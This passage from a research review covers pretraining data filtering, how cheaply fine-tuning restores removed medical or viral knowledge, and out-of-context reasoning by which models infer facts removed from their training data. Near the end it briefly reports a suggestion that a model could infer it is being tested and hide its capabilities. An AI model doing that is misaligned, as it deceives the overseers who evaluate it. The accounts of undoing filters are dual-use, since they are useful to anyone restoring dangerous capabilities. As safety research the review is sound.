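At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The values for smaller models appear only on a chart, where the slowdown rises with model size for both kinds of filter.

A worked example shows what these factors mean. By the usual estimates of six operations per weight per token and twenty tokens per weight, the largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Dividing by the slowdown gives the unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well:

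```
Token removal       4 × 10²⁰ / 7,000  ≈  6 × 10¹⁶    about 22 million weights
Document filter     4 × 10²⁰ / 30     ≈  1.3 × 10¹⁹  about 330 million weights
```

After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 22 million, one eightieth of its size. The factor is uncertain, since 22 million weights is well below the smallest model in the main series and the estimate probably relies on extending a trend line. The measure also favours token filtering somewhat, because a model that was never trained to predict the word "catheter" will give it a low probability whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this advantage for masking, and they also tested their largest models on questions.

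The filtered models improve more slowly as they grow. If that trend continued, the model would need even more training on filtered text than the 7,000-fold slowdown suggests to match its unfiltered counterpart.

But they do improve. A rising slowdown is compatible with a filtered model that keeps getting better at the removed subject, as these invented figures show:

| Computing used | Unfiltered error | Filtered error | Slowdown |
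|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

In the last row, the filtered model is as good as an unfiltered model that used 100 units. The slowdown has risen from 1 to 100, but the filtered model's error has halved. A developer who cares about how much harm a model could do therefore needs to check the third column as well as the fourth.

### Medicine without medical facts

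The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and in the humanities hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

The models' written answers show what general language ability produces without medical facts. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold "is characterized by a lack of heat" and gave a temperature in degrees. The answer was fluent but useless because it relied on the everyday meaning of "cold." The model trained with masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media.

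The filtered models could still recognise when text was medical. After the researchers trained the chat versions to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model often refused ordinary requests too. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training.

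To compare the damage to biology, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. A later experiment supports this less clearly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained their own models on FineWeb-Edu with medicine filtered out. At about a billion weights, with each filter removing a fifth of the tokens, they measured how much the loss on correct answers rose:

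| Filter | Medical questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| **Tokens** | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering reduced the model's medical ability far more, but with either filter the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine. These figures come from one setting of each filter, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison across many settings. They still suggest that a developer who wants the larger effect on medicine should expect to lose some ability in biology.

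### Teaching the field afterwards

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical research papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The trend with size reversed here, with larger models needing fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their pretraining to undo the filter. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal still took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that scrambles a model's knowledge after pretraining. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

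Glarou and Jaggi give the actual numbers for their models. The columns headed "per million" divide the fine-tuning tokens by the model's pretraining tokens, at twenty per weight:

| Weights | Document filter: tokens to undo | Per million | Token filter: tokens to undo | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **113 million** | 130,000 | 58 | 160,000 | 71 |
| **224 million** | 120,000 | 27 | 180,000 | 40 |
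| **521 million** | 120,000 | 12 | 180,000 | 17 |
| **1.03 billion** | 100,000 | 5 | 230,000 | 11 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one book. The number of tokens needed to undo the document filter barely changed while pretraining grew ninefold, so the recovery ratio fell to about a twelfth of its starting value. The token filter held up a little better, although the researchers used a stricter version of it on the largest model.

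One book can't contain much of medicine, and the test makes recovery look easier than it is. The filtered model had just been trained on the kind of research paper used in the test, while the unfiltered model had been trained mainly on web pages. Some of the gain must come from learning how such papers are written. When O'Brien's team tested knowledge with quiz questions, 305 million tokens were not enough for the filtered models to catch up.

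Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make it harder to teach the model medicine later. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This added about 2% to the computation needed for training. In a model with about a billion weights, undoing it took 2.09 million training tokens. That was twenty times as many as undoing the document filter took, but only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

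The developer would find it even easier to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that masking that starts 40% of the way through training is about a tenth as effective as masking from the beginning. Since most of the benefit comes early, they suggest that a developer could finish a filtered model for the public, then continue training a copy for trusted users on the removed text.

### The same experiment with proteins

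Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of a protein. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again grew with size. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study by Roland and colleagues (2026) that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights.

The protein experiment also shows how much filtered models improve with size on viral proteins, which were missing from their training data. The researchers compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement on ranking. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. On viral proteins,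 the filtered models gained a little over a third as much from size as the unfiltered ones, presumably because viral proteins obey much of the same chemistry as others.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance and cost under $80 for the largest model. But larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens relative to their pretraining tokens, contrary to Rathi and Radford's result. By the six-operations estimate, fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% to 0.15% as many tokens as pretraining at 150 million weights, and 0.25% to 0.42% at 3 billion.

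Part of the disagreement arises because fine-tuning is measured as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas larger language models in the medical experiments got more pretraining text, which by itself makes a fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share. The protein researchers also found two opposing effects of model size. A larger model learns more from each step of fine-tuning, but the filter leaves it further behind. The second effect was stronger in their experiment, but nobody can yet predict which will be stronger in a much larger language model.

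### Learning without the books and with them

A slowdown of 7,000 is compatible with recovery from one or two books of text because the two figures measure different things. The slowdown measures how much filtering slows a model's learning of medicine during training, and the recovery figure measures how much medical text the model needs to learn it afterward. Similarly, someone who spends years in a library with no French books will learn very little French, and a clever reader will learn little more than a slow one. If both are then given a French textbook, the clever reader will probably be ahead within a week.

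The slowdown results favour the claim that general ability can't replace missing knowledge. If it could, larger models should have recovered more of what they lost to the filter, but in both medicine and virology they fell further behind. The retraining results favour the claim that missing knowledge is easy to supply, at least for anyone who can change the weights and has suitable text. A large slowdown is therefore most useful to a developer who keeps the weights private and controls what text the model is given.

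How hard it is to restore removed knowledge may also depend on more than what is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of an unfiltered model's weights, without changing its outputs, could make it slower to fine-tune than a filtered model.

### Far smaller than the models in use

Rathi and Radford trained their largest model with less than a fiftieth of the computing used for O'Brien's control model, which was itself weak. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few examples in its input. They want tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

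Errors in the labels make this more likely. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text and lowers the model's general performance.

Some evidence suggests that very large models can use text that smaller ones can't. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing, models trained on raw web pages would overtake models trained on pages filtered for quality. For some filters, however, this would take as many as 10³⁰ operations, over 400,000 times as many as training the largest Evo 2 took.

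There is little evidence from released models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and lists as an open problem how a model's size affects its ability to learn dangerous skills from harmless data. Medicine may also be unusually easy to filter because so much of its vocabulary is specific to the field. Computer security is harder because attackers and defenders read the same manuals, so removing the dangerous tokens would also remove much of what defenders need.

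## Working out facts that were removed from the training data

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave evidence for it in other documents. For example, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures may contain clues to a step in the papers the filter removed on a dangerous subject. If a model can combine such clues during training, it could work out the missing fact itself.

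A model that works out a fact removed from its training data is doing what researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of the steps appear in the model's context window. In one of his examples, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner internally. Evans accepts that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered the answer. Inferring a removed fact is harder than answering the Nobel question, because the evidence may be spread across hundreds of documents that each reveal very little.

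### An unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with each city's name replaced by a code such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply pick a close neighbour.

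A few distances are enough to fix a location. The points 9,090 km from Los Angeles form a circle on the globe, and so do the points 6,590 km from Delhi. The circles cross twice, at Paris and in the open Pacific south of Japan, and a third distance decides between them:

```
Distance to      From Paris    From the Pacific point
Los Angeles       9,090 km      9,090 km
Delhi             6,590 km      6,590 km
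Santiago         11,650 km      about 16,500 km
```

The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. But they used 500 known cities for each code, enough for the errors to largely cancel. Somebody who combined all the distances could place the city to within 10 or 20 km.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about the codes, with no distances in the input. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. Asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. A model might score well by answering "Paris" to everything, so the baseline for naming cities was how often the model named each city when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline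 was the model before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 beat both baselines, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

When the team instead put up to 200 of the statements in the input of an ordinary GPT-3.5, the model did no better than the baseline. In O'Brien's experiment, putting the information in the input was the easier way to get the model to use it, but that input stated the answer. Here the model had to calculate the answer, and the researchers didn't let it write out any working. A current model that could write out its working would probably find Paris from such a list. A developer could at least read that working, but would have no such record of what a model infers during training.

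### Functions and biased coins

In another task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 arithmetic functions meaningless six-letter names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs. With an invented name, the task looks like this:

```
Training     bofuwi(3) → 17      bofuwi(-20) → -6
Question     What does bofuwi compute?
Answer       It adds 14.
```

The model could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions and could often work backwards from an output to an input. In a separate run, it learned functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, which are probably uncommon in its pretraining text.

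The coin task shows that models can learn a fact even when each training example carries very little evidence for it. Each example gave the result of one flip, and the model had to tell whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to get this right nine times out of ten. When asked directly, every model preferred the answer 80%. But models trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights therefore held usable information about the coins, although the models' own answers were unreliable.

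### Where the inference failed

Small changes to a task could make the model fail. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of identifying *x* + 5, for which it often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. It also struggled with two-step functions such as 3*x* + 2. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, it did better than the baseline but still poorly.

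When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. Those distances easily distinguished the two cities, which are roughly 350 km apart. The model tended to answer with the more famous city, so the researchers used only famous ones in the main experiment. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A fact removed from all of a model's training data would be less familiar to it than Ankara was to GPT-3.5.

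A model can also infer things that are false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and traced correct generalisation and some false claims to the same mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not one causes the other. Suppose everyone from a certain town in the training text speaks Basque and also happens to play the cello. If a model is told that a new person comes from that town, it may conclude that she plays the cello as readily as that she speaks Basque. Someone who relied on a model to reconstruct a dangerous procedure would therefore need some way to tell the correct steps from the incorrect ones.

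Treutlein's team thought in 2024 that models were unlikely to work out removed facts in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both, so the ability may grow with scale. The team was cautious about that conclusion because OpenAI doesn't reveal how the two models differ.

### The model already knew Paris

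In the city experiment, GPT-3.5 had already read about Paris's location, country and food in pretraining. The only fact it lacked was which city the code stood for. To work out the city's location from its distances to Los Angeles and Delhi, it also needed to know where those cities are. Picking one city out of 5,000 takes log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12 bits of information. The fine-tuning data supplied those 12 bits, and pretraining supplied the rest of the answer.

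Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later studied how this works inside a model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, they repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They fine-tuned it with adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. With adapters in every layer, the model almost never answered the questions about the hidden city or function. An adapter in a single well-chosen layer worked better, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise the training examples.

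The researchers found that such an adapter added nearly the same list of numbers, apart from its size and sign, to the model's internal state whatever the text was about. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a single trained list of numbers that they added wherever the code appeared. It worked at least as well as the adapters on these tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept and uses it to answer many kinds of question, so training only has to steer the code towards it. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and their results for Tokyo were modest even in the best layers. But it explains how a model could learn about food from distances, since the vector for the code only has to lead to a concept that the model already connects with food.

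The same mechanism could explain the result of an experiment by Betley and colleagues, described in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), in which training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century generally. The bird names could have this effect only because the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about the period. Training talkie on bird names from the 1980s shouldn't make it behave as if it lived in the 1980s, because its original training data contains almost nothing about that decade.

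### Models that draw their own map

Some models trained on one narrow kind of data can work out a hidden structure without broad knowledge to start from. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on only geometric relations between 5,075 real cities. A typical line of training data was `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. The data included no city names or coordinates, but a simple probe could read the cities' coordinates from the models' internal numbers, and a model trained on all seven kinds of relation had arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

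Researchers have reached a similar result for streets, after some disagreement. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict taxi turns in Manhattan and concluded that their model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) analysed the most accurate of these models, trained on random routes, and found a highly faithful map inside it.

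So a narrow model can build a world model, meaning an internal picture of how the things in its data relate to each other, but it needs far more evidence than GPT-3.5 needed for Paris. Placing 5,000 cities to one part in a thousand on each axis takes about 20 bits per city, or 100,000 bits in all, and all of them had to come from the training data.

The map also contains only the kinds of relationships that are in the data. Park's model could work out how far one code is from another, but nothing in its data connects a code with a name, a country or a meal. Rotating or flipping a flat map leaves all the distances the same, so a model trained only on distances can't learn which way is north. This is a small example of davidad's argument that reasoning can't choose between worlds that would produce the same data.

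Park also tested how well a model adds to a map it has already built. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that included them. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but after training on distances, it could use them only in questions about distance. By contrast, training on distances and directions had been enough for GPT-3.5 to answer questions about food. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-3.5 already represented Paris, while the Atlantis cities were new to Park's model, although the models also differ enormously in size. The success with angles shows that a model can sometimes add new places to its existing map.

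A larger gap in the training data was harder to close. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one anywhere else. These models formed two separate maps. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing data, which covered all seven kinds of relation between cities in the Americas and cities elsewhere. The two maps smeared into each other without merging. On a new task involving angles between cities on both sides, the models scored about 11%, and none of 25 runs scored above the range the researchers counted as failure.

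The maps could be joined by training a model to copy the internal numbers of another model that had been trained on mixed data from the start. This method requires someone to train an unrestricted model first, which counts against the claim that missing knowledge is easy to supply. However, the models had only six layers, and a large language model may do better.

Chance also affects what a model can infer. Yang and Park trained 278 models on the same mixed data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Their final losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on the new task, their scores on questions across the divide ranged from 7% to 50%. If larger models vary as much, a developer who tests one restricted model learns little about what another model trained on the same data will be able to infer.

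### Removing one topic or keeping only one field

This kind of inference works best when a developer removes only one topic from general text, because the model still learns a lot about related topics. Whether the model can work out a removed fact depends on what the remaining text implies. The fact may be a new combination of things the model knows, as City 50337 was. But people learned many facts about chemistry and disease only by doing experiments, and if the remaining text is equally compatible with several results, a model can only guess which is right. The small filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues seem to have rarely worked out the removed facts from the other biology in their training data.

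Ordinary text is also a much less convenient source of hints than Treutlein's data, which gave the models about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. In pretraining, the hints are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make inference harder, but think the greater variety of the data could also help. To measure how well models infer facts from such data, researchers could choose a harmless fact, remove every document that states it, keep the indirect evidence, and train models of several sizes on what remains. Comparing these with models trained without the indirect evidence would show how much the hints contributed.

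A developer can't easily filter out hints, because a document that contains one may look harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that directs unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, which the developer can then delete. Such methods have worked even when the developer identified only half of the harmful examples, a rate at which filtering fails. They might also remove some of what a model infers from hints, if the inferred knowledge ends up in the same part of the network.

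For a model with goals of its own, the important hints may be about its situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could infer from scattered, seemingly unimportant facts that someone is testing it, and then hide what it can do. A general language model has read about software tests and AI, so it would need only a few clues to recognise a test.

A model trained on only one field is like Park's models. It may infer a lot within the field, including things nobody has written down. To infer anything outside the field, it needs data that connect the field with the rest of the world. A collection of bare formulas has almost no such data. Textbooks have some, but a mortgage exercise doesn't reveal what a bank's computers run on or who guards the building.

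This protection weakens as the model's knowledge accumulates. A model that has read about cities needs only 12 bits of information to identify Paris, but one that hasn't must first work out a whole geography. Each subject a narrow model learns about, whether from a user's documents or from mistakes such as misdated volumes getting past historical filters, reduces the evidence it needs to work out the next.
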